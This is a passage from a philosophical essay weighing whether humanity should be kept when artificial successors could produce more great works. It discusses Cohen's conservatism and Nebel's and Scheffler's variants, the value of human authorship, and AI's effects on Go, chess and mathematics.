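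Hong can still compare the shared future with successors alone, because humans have already existed and so belong to both histories. But then the works humans have already made should count too. Suppose there were 400 of them before any successor appeared. The shared future would score √450 + √900, or about 51.2, and successors alone √400 + √1,000, or about 51.6. The ranking reverses once there are more than about 213 past human works, so the achievements of people like Euclid and Bach would weaken the case for having any human mathematicians or composers in future.

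Hong discusses a similar oddity about well-being. To decide which of two equally well-off people should get a chocolate bar, we might have to find out how happy one person's people were in ancient Egypt. He is content with that result because he thinks a group's past matters when we consider reparations for oppression. But reparations make sense because somebody was wronged, and it is hard to see why a glorious past should reduce humanity's claim to a future.

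Hong's theory can also favor small groups too much. It may imply that we should create one more moderately happy member of a tiny royal family rather than double the well-being of an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. He suggests that applying Hurka's rule within each group might make this result less extreme. But he is also prepared to accept it, since a theory that always favored the larger group might require us to give all our resources to insects.

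### Variety and the token population

Hurka's 1983 paper opens with a remark by Thomas Aquinas, which Hong quotes. An angel may be better than a stone, but it doesn't follow that two angels are better than an angel and a stone. Similarly, even if each successor's work is as good as ours or better, a world with both human work and theirs might be better than one with only more of theirs.

How much variety humans add depends on the subject. A theorem about primes is the same whoever proves it, although people might choose different problems or find proofs that a faster mind would pass over. Human art seems harder to duplicate. A novelist who was once a child and knows she will die may write things that would not occur to a being with no childhood and no expectation of death. A successor that wanted to write such novels might learn how from ours.

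Shiller considers the objection that we should preserve humanity for the sake of diversity, as we preserve gorillas, giant pandas and blue whales. He agrees that a world full of identical artificial creatures would lack something, however good their lives. But humans have rather similar bodies and minds and share many goals. With the resources needed for a large human population, designers could create artificial communities that differed from one another much more than people do.

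His reply is strong against anyone who wants variety in general. Suppose humans were replaced by a second kind of successor, as different from the first as we are, which made 100 works with the resources humans would have used. The formula in the last row of the table would give this future √900 + √100, or 40, which is more than the 37.1 for a future with humans. Hong could refuse the comparison because the groups are different, but someone who values variety has no obvious reason to. To favour humans in particular, that person needs to explain what is good about the way humans differ from the first successors.

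She might say that natural variety matters more than designed variety. Shiller has little sympathy with this, and adds that humans have been very bad for natural variety. An artificial population might need only part of the Earth and leave the rest to wild species. He also suggests that it may be unfair to create beings with worse lives merely to add variety. That worry has some force if human lives are wretched, but less if they are good but fall short of the best possible.

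His last reply is to propose keeping a token human population. He thinks that if preserving a species has value, it is unlikely to require many members, and he cites Hurka's paper on population in support. But Hurka's idea also counts against replacing humans completely. If later members of a group add less value, the first members add the most, and complete replacement would remove even those.

With this reply, Shiller concedes that a future without any people might be worse than one with a few. His thesis calls for human extinction, which the survival of even small communities would rule out. But he concedes very little about resources, since nearly all of them would still go to successors. The practical result is similar on the square-root version of Hong's theory. A tenth of a per cent of the resources that now support about eight billion people would support about eight million, slightly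 fewer than live in Switzerland. Classical Athens produced a lot of philosophy and drama with far fewer people.

If a token population made one great work and successors made two fewer as a result, the future would score √998 + √1, or about 32.6. That is better than the 31.6 for successors alone, but well below 37.1. Shiller's small communities might not produce even one great work, since they might have nobody to train a violinist or follow a new proof. Their presence would then add nothing to any row of the table. Someone who still wanted to keep these communities would care about the people rather than their works, just as people want to save giant pandas for reasons other than achievement.

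## Keeping what is valuable instead of replacing it with something better

People who want to save giant pandas would not accept a new and equally interesting bear in their place. G. A. Cohen, a Marxist political philosopher at Oxford, thought that everyone sane has some of this loyalty to things that already exist. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. If he is right, the schoolteacher could admit that a universe of successors would contain more good than one with people in it, and still have a reason to keep the people. She would be denying the fifth premise, that we should want the better outcome.

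Cohen complained about people who happily swap a fine statue for a slightly better one, and he supported the complaint with a remark about language. When you acquire something good, you can sensibly say that you will value it until something better comes along. You can't in the same way say that you will *cherish* it until then, because although that might prove to be an accurate prediction, it isn't a decision to cherish it.

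He argues, roughly, that a thing with final value is worth cherishing, and that this gives us reason to regret its destruction in itself. Someone who cares only about how much value there is can regret that nobody replaced a lost statue, but not that it was lost. He concludes that we should care about valuable things as well as the value in them, and that we are right to be biased towards the ones we have.

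Cohen distinguishes valuing something as the particular valuable thing it is from valuing it because of its special relation to oneself. He was attached to an old pencil eraser, for example, that he didn't think especially valuable, and a stranger would have had no reason to mourn its loss. If humanity is like the eraser, only humans have a reason to be sorry if it disappears, and their reason is a kind of partiality, but if it is like the statue, a visiting alien would have a reason too.

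Cohen also had a vaguer idea, that we must accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to our purposes. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) describes one of his examples, a man who slowly replaces his fleshly parts with artificial ones. Cohen found the wish for mastery over everything repugnant, so he would presumably have disliked Moravec's hope of moving people into machines. But it is unclear what accepting the given requires of someone who, like Sutton, believes succession is coming anyway.

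### Respect for what exists

Nebel calls Cohen's main view *existential conservatism*. On this view, we have reason to preserve an existing thing that has final value, even when something of equal or greater value could replace it, though other reasons can outweigh this one. Since final value can be relational, the view also covers things like Princess Diana's dresses, which people treasure because she wore them.

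The principle is based on respect. Nobody regrets an accidental exchange of ten-dollar bills, because money is only a means. Cohen inferred that people who feel as little regret about the statue are treating it as a means too. Nebel doubts the inference. If you lose one of Diana's dresses while acquiring another that she wore just as often, it isn't obvious that you have much to regret, even if you care about such dresses for their own sake. Samuel Scheffler, who defends a different version of conservatism, gives a similar example of a painter called Jill, who wants to make new paintings but has no interest in maximising the amount of art in the world or preserving the art already there. She cares about paintings rather than some quantity of beauty in them, yet she isn't a conservative. So even if we should care about valuable things themselves, it doesn't follow that we should prefer those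 that exist to those that could.

The principle also seems to cover too much. Sandcastles and chalk drawings on the pavement can have final value, but we have no reason to make them last as long as possible. Cohen said it is in the nature of bonfires and shooting stars to disappear. One could add that a permanent sandcastle would be less charming. But someone who lets it go for that reason seems to care about its charm and not about the sandcastle, which is the attitude Cohen criticised. Pleasant sensations are also a counterexample, since we gladly exchange them for better ones.

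Existential conservatism also has trouble with valuable things that have been lost. The second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* has not survived. Nebel imagines that we find a counterfeit, written by the medieval philosopher Averroes, and could get the real book back by destroying it. Existential conservatism gives us a reason to keep the counterfeit and none to recover the original. Or suppose that All Souls, Cohen's Oxford college, starts to host children's birthday parties and turns itself into a Christian rock label. If the fellows could reverse this the next morning, a conservative should surely want them to, but Cohen's principle supports only the college that now exists. Quigley points out that the counterfeit and the record label are probably worth less than what they replaced, so anyone would want the originals back, and the examples therefore prove less than they seem to. The harder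 case for conservatives is a replacement that is at least as good as the original. Even there, Cohen accepted that his principle favours the replacement, though he thought this a shortcoming.

The principle's wide reach appeals to the teacher at first, because it covers every living person, as well as humanity and human mathematics if they have final value of their own. But it would cover our successors equally as soon as they existed. If they had already replaced us and could recreate us from stored DNA by sacrificing some of themselves, existential conservatism would give them a reason to leave us in storage.

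Bader (2013), reviewing *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that reprints Cohen's essay, explains that Cohen's bias extends to things that will exist later, provided that their existence doesn't depend on the choice we are making. People who will be born only if we go on having children fail this condition, so the case for having them has to rest on humanity itself. Bader also points out the odd consequence that if something will be replaced whatever we do, it and its replacement both count as existing, and the bias applies equally to both. Losing the old thing is then no cause for regret, as long as the new one, considered as a particular thing, is just as valuable. On this reading, if Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, a follower of Cohen has no reason to be sorry about it. Yet most people would be sorrier to learn that humanity was certain to be replaced than to learn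 that it was merely in danger.

### Attachment

Scheffler's view, which Nebel calls *attitudinal conservatism*, is that if we value something worth valuing, we have reason to preserve it, even when something as good or better could replace it. This is because valuing a friendship, for example, partly means seeing yourself as having reasons to look after it, and if the friendship really is valuable, you do have those reasons. Valuing also involves attachment, and Scheffler thinks we can be attached only to things we are acquainted with, which rules out things that don't exist yet. The teacher may admire the idea of a successor's mathematics, but she can't be attached to it as she is to the mathematics she has taught for forty years.

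This handles the earlier cases better. We value a chalk drawing partly because the rain will wash it away, so valuing it gives us no reason to preserve it. We don't become attached to passing sensations, though we may be attached to kinds of sensation. If people lost the capacity for sexual pleasure and gained a greater capacity for intellectual pleasure, Nebel thinks the loss would be regrettable even if they felt better overall. That example is closer to the teacher's problem than the examples about statues are, because successors might enjoy themselves more than we do without having any of our enjoyments. We can stay attached to a lost original, such as the old All Souls, for a while after it has gone, and it would take us time to grow fond of the record label.

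But Scheffler's principle seems to cover too little. Nebel says he doesn't value opera, Christianity, Slavic literature or your children, but that it would be wrong of him to let any of them be destroyed if he could easily prevent it. Scheffler could answer that the loss would hurt the people who do value them. But Nebel thinks he should prevent the loss even if those people would come to love the replacement and end up very slightly better off, in which case harm can't be the reason. There are also things nobody values because nobody has come across them, such as a wilderness on another planet. Nebel thinks we would have a reason to leave that planet alone even if we could build a more beautiful one out of it.

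If memory binds us to a lost thing, we could presumably be bound in the same way to something we have only imagined. Quigley accepts this and replaces acquaintance with familiarity, which comes in degrees. In his example, a person has spent years designing a dream house, and it would be disrespectful to build them a different one, even if it were slightly better and they would eventually prefer it. Quigley expects familiarity to favour existing things most of the time, because imaginary ones keep changing in our minds. Still, people like Faggella have spent years thinking about the successor they hope for. If they picture it in enough detail, Quigley's theory may give them the same kind of reason to create it that the teacher has to keep human mathematics going.

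Attitudinal conservatism protects living people as long as somebody values them, and nearly everyone at least values their own life. It protects humanity and mathematics as long as people value those. Scheffler thinks we care about humanity's future more deeply than we realise, because so much else that we value depends on people living after us. But attachments fade, and in Astral Codex Ten's story people come to prefer robots to real relationships. If their grandchildren didn't value humanity as such, attitudinal conservatism would give them no reason to keep it going, although the teacher would have had one.

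### What is good for the thing itself

Nebel offers a third view, *object-affecting conservatism*. He thinks Cohen was right that some people care about value when they should care about the things that have it, but he traces the mistake to Moore's picture of goodness as a quantity, like mass, with people as its containers. That picture implies that we should replace any container with a larger one.

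Nebel uses two other kinds of value. A thing has *status-value* if it is worth caring about for its own sake, as when Kantians say that a person has dignity and not a price. Status-value is not a quantity, so we can't produce more of it as we might produce more pleasure. The second kind is what is good for a particular being. Nebel connects the two by holding that if something is worth caring about for its own sake, we have reason to want things to go well for it. He concludes that we have reason to preserve a thing with status-value when, and because, its preservation is good for it, even if something no less worth caring about could replace it.

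Both conditions are necessary. Survival might be good for the Nazi Party, but the party isn't worth caring about for its own sake. Pleasure is good in itself for whoever feels it, but it fails too because it has no interests of its own. A chalk drawing might meet both conditions. It could be bad for the drawing to be rubbed out before the artist meant it to fade, but no better for it to last forever than to fade as intended. Nebel says the same of conversations, which can end too early but need not go on once they have reached their point.

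Nebel explains why creating a better replacement doesn't make up for a loss by appealing to the principle, familiar from person-affecting views, that nobody becomes better off by coming into existence. If a woman had never existed, that would not have been worse for anyone. But a woman who already exists can be better off if she goes on living, because her life as a whole will be better. Caring about people for their own sake therefore gives us a reason to keep them alive, but no reason to create more people or to create successors, however happy they would be.

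How much this protects depends on which things have a good of their own. Perhaps only people and other sentient creatures do. But water seems good for a plant, and Kraut thinks that things can also be good for artefacts and purposeful activities. Nebel prefers a broad view, on which bulldozing an ecosystem is bad for the ecosystem and ending a friendship is bad for the friendship, but he doesn't insist on it. Quigley is sceptical that the everyday wish to keep things could rest on anything so controversial. He observes that most people share that wish, and that most of them also eat factory-farmed pigs, whose claim to be worth caring about for their own sake is much more secure than a painting's. He adds that if ecosystems do have such a status, we could simply say that they have moral rights, without appealing to conservatism.

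### If births simply fall

A peaceful decline doesn't shorten anyone's life. By the principle Nebel relies on, the children who are never born are not worse off for it. If only people and animals have status-value, the decline doesn't conflict with object-affecting conservatism. The last generation might be lonely, which would be bad for them, but Shiller proposed giving them artificial company.

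The decline goes against the principle only if humanity itself is worth caring about and extinction is bad for humanity beyond what it means for any human being. People sometimes talk this way. *‘Humanity’* observes that few of us, when pressed, think humanity is simply all the humans now living, and that we treat it almost as a corporate body, independent of its members. But corporate bodies are not obvious candidates for status-value. We may be sorry when a firm closes after two hundred years, but usually for the sake of the people who worked there.

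One can value humanity's survival without supposing that survival is good for humanity. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) compares two reasons for ensuring that there are people in the distant future. One is to maximise the number of happy lives, and the other is that sustaining humanity is the appropriate response to its final value. A successor with a happier life would satisfy someone moved by the first reason as well as a human would, but not someone moved by the second. Frick's idea is closer to Cohen's than to Nebel's because it is about responding to humanity's value, not its interests. Its defenders therefore have to explain why humanity's value is a reason to preserve it when a bonfire's is not.

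One could also argue that humanity may have a natural end, like a conversation or a piece of music, and that reaching it would not mean anything had gone wrong. But unlike a piece of music, human history has no composer who decided where it should end, so if it has a proper ending, it is hard to see how we could recognise it.

If a purposeful activity can have a good of its own, it is presumably good for mathematics to continue. Mathematics is different, though, because an activity can pass to new people and remain the same activity, as chess did when Europeans took it up. If successors learned mathematics from us and carried on with our problems, mathematics might be thriving. The teacher couldn't then appeal to the good of mathematics to keep people involved, unless she wanted to preserve *human* mathematics in particular.

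The table shows when each view gives a reason to keep something that successors might replace.

| What might be replaced | Existential | Attitudinal | Object-affecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | Always | If someone values them | Always |
| Humanity, when births fall to zero | If humanity has final value of its own | While people value it | Only if humanity has status-value and extinction is bad for it |
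| Human mathematics | If the practice has final value | While people value it | Only if the practice has status-value and a good of its own |
| Successors, once they exist | If they have final value | If someone values them | If they have status-value and survival is good for them |

We can object to killing the people in the top row without appealing to conservatism. The gentle decline is the case that tests the teacher's view. In that case, the version of conservatism that best explains what is wrong with replacing a person gives the weakest reason to keep humanity.

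### Whether the old thing is simply worth more

Consequentialists hold that we should do whatever has the best results. Sass's *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* sets out how they can try to explain Cohen's examples without giving up that view. If history can give a thing final value, as it does with Lincoln's pen, an old building may be worth more than a modern one with better offices. The quaint traditions of All Souls may have final value too, and they probably keep up morale. We should then preserve these things because doing so maximises value. Even if a philosopher stipulates that the new building is slightly better, all things considered, people may still think of the old one as better and answer accordingly. Consequentialists also have a simple test for when to give something up, which is whether the replacement would be worth more in total.

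The teacher could use this reply herself. People have done mathematics for thousands of years, and such an unbroken tradition may have final value. If the tradition is worth more than 50 great works, the shared future is a better outcome than a future with successors alone. She can then accept the fifth premise and want the better outcome while still keeping the people.

Sass states the consequentialist's case but ends with a reply for the conservative, suggesting that the reason to preserve a thing can be stronger than the reason to create it. Suppose the reason to preserve a cathedral has a weight of 98, the reason to build one just like it 90, and the reason to build a theme park 95. A town that already has the cathedral should keep it, even though a town with an empty site should build the theme park. To make the comparison fair, Sass imagines that planning regulations delay the theme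 park so long that a new cathedral would be just as historic by the time the park opened. Similarly, someone deciding which universe to create might prefer one with 1,000 great works and no humans, but people who already live in a universe with humans have a stronger reason to keep humans in it.

A consequentialist might say that the cathedral is worth more because it exists. Sass finds this puzzling, because existence adds nothing to the value of a cinema or a state of happiness. He prefers to explain the difference in terms of respect. Knocking down a war memorial to make room for a theme park would insult the dead, whereas choosing to build the theme park instead of the memorial in the first place might not. Alternatively, keeping up a connection with one's heritage may be part of a good life. Regret follows the same pattern. Colleagues would worry about an executive who was distraught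 at moving to a slightly better office. But if a painter turned a good picture into a great one by painting over it, nobody would reproach an art lover who cried over the loss of the good one.

Sass's explanation works well for cathedrals, but it may not require any people. A heritage needs someone to look after it, and successors might do this very well, mending the stained glass, keeping Euclid in print and tending the war graves for longer than we would. Respect for the human past would then be a reason to want successors who share that respect. To make it a reason for keeping humans, the teacher would have to say that living people are part of the heritage as well as its custodians.

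### Loyalty or bias

Richard Chappell, a philosopher who defends utilitarianism, once called Cohen's argument the best objection to utilitarianism he had come across, but he rejects its starting premise that everything with final value is worth cherishing. We love particular people and wouldn't exchange them for better ones. Chappell thinks this bias is fortunate but not strictly rational, and he accuses Cohen of turning it into a principle that binds even impartial spectators. A utilitarian can already explain why we shouldn't destroy a Tintoretto that Bob adores, since Bob would be worse off. Chappell sees no reason to believe Cohen's further claim that the painting's destruction would be regrettable even if nobody cared about it.

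Quigley has an answer that a utilitarian could accept. People who are always ready to trade what they have for something better tend to be miserable, so it is good for us to be content with some of what we have, though nobody should put up with everything in a spouse. This answer justifies loyalty by the contentment it brings to people alive now. It gives them a good reason not to dwell on whether successors would be better, but after a peaceful decline there would be no people left to be discontented.

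A related suspicion is that conservative intuitions come from *status quo bias*, a preference for things as they are only because they are that way. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord 2006) offers a way to detect this bias and applies it to proposals to enhance human intelligence. When people think it would be bad to raise some quantity, we should ask them whether it would also be bad to lower it. If they say yes, they must believe that the present level is the best one nearby, and they should explain why. The LessWrong entry *reversal test* gives the example of lifespan. Someone who opposes longer lives should either welcome shorter ones or show that the current length is ideal. Very few of the possible lengths could be the best, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the current one were among them.

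Suppose the teacher lives in the shared future and objects to moving land and energy from humans to successors. If she would also object to moving them the other way, she seems to think the present division is exactly right, and the test gives her reason to doubt that. But she might welcome a move the other way, or she might not mind a smaller human share and object only to its reaching zero. Going from a few people to none differs from earlier reductions because it ends humanity.

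Cohen knew of the test and thought it didn't apply to him. Bostrom and Ord ask only whether a change would have good consequences, and they leave open whether other kinds of moral consideration matter. Cohen never claimed that the status quo was the best arrangement available, and he admitted that keeping things can mean passing up something better. This answers the test, but people may still cling to what they have because of a quirk of psychology. If so, their reactions to the statue are poor evidence of what we have reason to preserve, just as they would be poor evidence of what is best.

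Other philosophers have tried to limit the reversal test's challenge to conserving what is valuable. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they missed one way to provide the reason it requires. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) proposes avoiding the problem by basing the reason to conserve a thing on the features that make it valuable.

The most interesting attempt to support Cohen is a thought experiment in O'Brien's *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021), which argues that Cohen's own examples fail to do so. As Quigley describes it, the thought experiment compares two possible histories with no beginning or end. In one, a valuable thing has always existed until a certain moment, when it is destroyed. In the other, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. It exists for equally long in both, so the amount of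 value doesn't explain why anyone would prefer the history without the destruction. Status quo bias doesn't obviously explain it either, because neither history is the status quo. Quigley grants that some people have this preference but thinks it too weak to explain the loyalty that Cohen attributed to every sane person. He isn't sure that being indifferent between the two histories would be a reason to question anyone's sanity.

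### How many works humanity is worth

Even if Cohen is right, the teacher needs to know how strong the reason is. In the running example, a reason to preserve humanity in the shared future has to outweigh 50 great works. If the only way to keep humans were to have no successors at all, it would have to outweigh 900. Cohen says that his bias holds within limits but declines to say what they are, explaining that philosophers like him care more about which ingredients go into the cake than about their proportions.

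In *The Truth in Conservatism*, a blog post about an earlier version of the paper, Harry Brighouse (2007) objects that how much one value weighs against another is a philosophical question, and that people need the answer when they have to act. Hurka replies in a comment that philosophers do compare values in general terms, but may be no better than anyone else at exact comparisons, and possibly worse.

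Cohen's examples involve replacements that are only somewhat better. Whether replacing humans fits this pattern depends on what we count as being replaced. A total of 1,000 works may look only somewhat better than 950. But if we compare only the 50 human works with the 100 that successors would make from the same resources, the replacement is twice as good, and the bias would have to be worth as much as the 50 works it protects. Suppose instead that human life as a whole, with its friendships and childhoods, is worth as much as 1,000 great works, and that the successors who would replace us would live equally well and make 50 more great works than we would. The replacement is then only 5 per cent better, and a modest bias would be enough to justify keeping us.

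Bader asks how the size of the bias depends on the thing it favours. It might be proportional to the thing's value, or it might be a fixed bonus for each valuable thing. If it is fixed, the bonuses for eight billion living people would add up to an enormous reason against killing everyone. But a peaceful decline takes nothing from any of them, so the bonus would apply only to humanity and perhaps a few of its practices. The whole case for continuing would then depend on how large a bonus we gave to a single thing.

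Bader also shows that a bonus for existing things makes the right answer depend on past mistakes. Suppose that whatever population is in place gets a bonus of 100 works. The shared future would make 950 works, so it scores 1,050. Successors that would make 1,000 works shouldn't replace it, but a better kind that would make 1,060 should. If somebody chooses the worse kind by mistake, those successors then get the bonus and score 1,100, so nobody has a reason to replace them with the better kind.

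Bader concludes that we shouldn't explain why existing things matter in themselves by giving them extra value. He thinks it more promising to say that they have a status we must respect, as Nebel says of people. If so, we can't express the reason to preserve humanity as a number and add it to 950. But if that reason has limits, as Cohen thought, it must still be right to let humanity go for some number of great works, and the teacher can't tell from humanity's status whether that number is nearer to 50 or to 50 million.

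## Whether it matters that a human did it

The schoolteacher can also defend the 50 human works in the shared future by denying that they are worth only 50. She can say that a proof is better because a human found it. This rejects the second premise, that an achievement's value does not depend on who achieved it, and lets her put a number on her view.

If *w* is again the weight of a human work, the shared future is better than successors alone only when *w* is above 2, because each human work takes the place of two by successors. At a *w* of 1.5, the teacher would prefer any human work to an equally great one by a successor, but successors alone would still come out ahead, by 1,000 to 975. For the shared future to be better, more than half of a human proof's value would have to come from a human having found it, rather than from its depth or anything else about it.

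The threshold rises with successors' efficiency. If they could make 120 works from the resources behind one of ours, the ratio Shulman and Bostrom imagined for digital lives, *w* would have to exceed 120. A high *w* also has awkward consequences. At a *w* of 20, humans alone score 2,000 and the shared future 1,900, so the teacher would have to turn successors away even if they meant to leave us in peace.

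### The dress and the proof

In *Rethinking intrinsic value*, Shelly Kagan (1998) argues that a thing's value as an end may depend partly on its relations to other things, and sometimes even on its usefulness. His example is Lincoln's pen, which seems good for its own sake because of what Lincoln did with it. A human proof might be good in a similar way. Korsgaard had earlier made a similar point about mink coats and enamelled frying pans. Someone may want such a frying pan for its own sake, but only if it cooks.

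Traditionalists say that we want Lincoln's pen only as a means to a connection with him. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that a wish for a connection with Princess Diana could explain how an admirer came to prize one of her dresses, but wouldn't show that the admirer prizes it only as a means. They also mention original paintings, which people value because the artist personally made them. A painting is more like a proof than a dress is, because the artist made the painting, while Diana only wore the dress.

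In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Tucker argues that none of these things can have final value, even by the standards of the philosophers who chose them as examples. If something is good for its own sake, it shouldn't owe its goodness to the goodness of something else. But the pen matters because it helped to bring about something good, and we would value the dress differently if Diana had been a villain. One could answer that a thing can be good for its own sake even if it owes part of its value to something else. Tucker replies that even a knife would then be good for its own sake, since its usefulness depends partly on its own shape. He thinks the pen, the dress and the coat have sentimental value instead.

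If human proofs are special because human beings are, Tucker's argument applies to them too. The teacher might not mind, because sentiment is a good reason to keep something, as with Cohen's old eraser. But sentiment gives a stranger no reason to count a human proof double, and *w* was meant to measure how good an outcome is, for strangers as well.

Even if the dress has final value, it may not add to the value of the world. Kagan says the world is richer for the pen's existence. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen are more doubtful about the dress, and suggest we might have reason to preserve it without thinking that it makes the world better. If human proofs are like the dress in this way, we should preserve the ones we have, but we needn't produce more. Euclid's proof will still be the work of a human after the last human has died, and successors could preserve it.

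Rarity makes this worse for the teacher. Kagan suggests that a thing can be valuable as an end because it is unique, and the philosopher John O'Neill says the same about rarity. If people stopped doing mathematics, the work they had already done might then become more valuable, just as collectors of a rare stamp don't want the post office to print more.

### What "human" might stand for

Humans write shopping lists, but this doesn't give the lists much value for their own sake. The pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation is special because of that deed. So human authorship can at most add to the value of something already worth having. It may do so only because human works have had some further quality that the works of humanity's successors could have too.

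Effort doesn't reliably distinguish human achievers, since a successor could struggle over a proof and a human prodigy might not. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposes something closer to commitment. He had used AI systems to make poems and pictures but hardly ever wanted to hang one on the wall, because he knew he could refresh the page and get a thousand others just as good. A person who says "this is my book" has spent part of a short life on it and can't write every other book she might have written. Aaronson expects our frailty and mortality to be what still makes us special when machines can do everything else.

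He admits that this is unfair to AIs, and it may only be a fact about how people use them now. A successor that wrote one symphony, kept no drafts and let nobody generate another version would have committed itself as firmly as Beethoven did. The idea also has little to do with mathematics, since generating a new answer doesn't change the fact that there are infinitely many primes.

Shared limits look more promising, but they may not be the whole explanation. We know from experience how hard it is to keep a long argument in mind, and we admire Euclid partly because he had the same limits. Suppose historians discovered that he came from another planet but had the lifespan and memory of an ordinary Greek, spent just as many evenings on the proof, and wrote it down because he wanted people to understand it. His effort, intentions and limits would be what the teacher had always supposed. If she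 were still disappointed, it would be because she had been proud that a human did it, just as the visitor's own people would presumably be delighted to learn that one of them had.

Karlan (2023), in *Human achievement and artificial intelligence*, imagines a violinist who springs into existence in a swamp three seconds before a concert and plays a Paganini concerto flawlessly. The violinist has no parents and has never practised, yet Karlan thinks his performance is a real achievement. Karlan uses the case to show that an achievement need not involve a struggle, but it also suggests that we can admire a performance without knowing of any human history behind it.

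O'Neill's own example of relational value is a wilderness that people have never touched. A successor could likewise value a theorem because no human helped produce it. If such relations add value, the teacher needs a reason to think that ours add more than the successor's.

A proof's value could also depend on humans even if no human wrote it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen distinguish the features that make a thing good from whatever makes those features count. The position on a chessboard determines whether a move is legal, but only because people adopted the rules. Similarly, a theorem might be good because it is deep, and depth might count only because we care about it. That wouldn't make a theorem better for having been proved by a human. On some views of this kind, our attitudes give value even to things in possible worlds where nobody shares them, so if we care about deep theorems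 wherever they occur, they could be good in a universe without us.

### Lee Sedol's retirement

Lee Sedol retired from professional Go three years after he lost 4–1 to the AI program AlphaGo. He said that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". Karlan notes that the politics of Korean Go may also have influenced his decision, but thinks his complaint deserves an answer whatever his motives.

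Sedol may have lost the chance to be the greatest Go player of all time, but Karlan thinks that this title adds little to the games that earn it. If the universe contained only five Go players, all of them bad, one of them would be the greatest ever, and it would hardly matter. He adds that a fighter jet could outpace Usain Bolt over 400 metres without making Bolt's running any less impressive. One could object that reasoning is different, because people have always known that some animals were faster than them but thought they had no rivals at reasoning. Karlan replies that, according to perfectionism, we should develop capacities that are distinctively human, even if we are not the only ones who have them. If we met aliens with wills like ours, exercising our own would be no less worthwhile.

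Comparing AlphaGo to a jet works only if AlphaGo is a tool rather than a competitor. Karlan doubts that AlphaGo achieved anything, because playing well isn't difficult for it and it probably lacks the beliefs and desires that an agent needs. But a conscious successor that wanted to win and had to work at it would be a competitor, and Bolt might feel differently about losing to a machine like that than about losing to a jet.

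John Danaher and Sven Nyholm are concerned with ordinary jobs. As Karlan summarises their 2020 article, a worker on an assembly line takes part in the complex and difficult task of making a car. When robots take over the line, the remaining workers may only maintain the robots and follow orders. Danaher and Nyholm call this loss of opportunities for achievement an *achievement gap*. A similar worry about Go is that AI training will make good play too easy to count as an achievement. Karlan answers that people will use the help to attempt harder things, unless they are already close to the limit of human ability. He points out that the best gymnastic vaults of the 1940s look childish compared with today's.

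He is more worried that people will stop doing some kinds of work altogether. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, does a job that used to require a biologist's skill and ingenuity. Learning to do it by hand would still be an achievement, but universities paid for that work because it was useful and are unlikely to pay for it as a game. The 50 human works in the shared future may also depend on someone being willing to support the people making them.

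Karlan mainly worries that only people with money will be able to train with the best AI. He wrote that he would be very surprised to see free copies of AlphaGo with anything like the original's computing power soon. But players don't need that much computing power. KataGo, a free program that can run on a home computer, was already stronger than any human.

A mathematician has more to lose than Sedol did, because nobody needed Sedol's moves. Dietz (2023), in *Too Easy, Too Good, Too Late?*, argues that our lives go better if we make *contributions*, achievements that leave the world better than it would otherwise have been. In his example, the gods let Sisyphus's boulder stay at the top of the hill, where it will become part of a temple, but they also send Heracles, who could easily push it up himself. Sisyphus can keep pushing, but it makes no difference and doesn't even save Heracles any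 effort.

This is likely to lower *w* in the shared future if successors would soon have proved the same theorems anyway. A human proof might have a weight of 3 in a future with humans alone but 1.5 in the shared future, where the teacher needs a weight above 2.

### Chess and Go since the machines won

Karlan cites a 2020 report that, more than twenty years after Deep Blue's victory, chess was more popular than ever, judging by registrations at the largest chess website. That site, Chess.com, passed 100 million members in December 2022. Not all of them play regularly, and the pandemic and a television series about a chess prodigy drove much of the boom. Still, unbeatable machines clearly don't deter everyone from playing.

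Grandmasters still compete for large prizes. According to Karlan, they have also adopted openings from chess engines, which have made play more complicated. When too many classical games end in draws, players can turn to faster forms of chess, where they have more room to improve.

Human play has also improved in Go. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin and colleagues, 2023) used a Go program to assess more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves rose significantly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also tried more moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and these new moves were better than the new moves of earlier years. Some of them may have come from the programs, so the study doesn't show how much credit the players deserve for the improvement.

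Chess and Go are easier cases for the teacher than mathematics. A chess move has no use outside the game, so a machine that finds a better one doesn't remove the reason for playing. Spectators follow a match partly because both players want to win and one of them will be unhappy to lose. But people who fund research on fluids usually do so to learn how fluids behave, though they may also enjoy watching a mathematician struggle with the problem.

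### The same picture with a different label

If people cared only about products, it shouldn't matter to them who painted a picture. Bellaiche and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, tested this in two studies with about 150 people each. All the pictures were by AI, but the researchers randomly labelled them "human-created" or "AI-created". In the first study, participants liked the pictures labelled "human-created" more and rated them as more beautiful, profound and valuable.

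The second study found the same pattern and examined possible reasons for it. The label's effect on liking and beauty ratings varied with how much of a story people saw in a picture and how much effort they thought had gone into it. This is some evidence that the "human" label partly stands for story and effort, at least for these participants. But the label's effect on how profound and valuable the pictures seemed depended more on people's attitudes to AI.

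These experiments measure people's attitudes, which don't settle what is valuable. People also tend to enjoy a wine more when they believe it is expensive, but that doesn't prove that the price improves the wine. If a work's history is part of its value, the participants responded to something that matters, but if only the picture counts, the label misled them. We also can't use the ratings to work out whether *w* is above 2, since a picture that scores four out of five isn't necessarily twice as good as one that scores two. It would be more relevant to ask people whether they would give up two pictures by AI to save one equally good picture by a human.

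### Mathematics in 2026

People can now see what it would be like for machines to take over much of mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that by the start of the year, shock at AI's power had given way to something more like wonder. Some mathematicians were leaving universities for technology companies. In September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) listed results from several companies, including a major improvement by a version of Claude on decades-old work related to the Riemann hypothesis of 1859.

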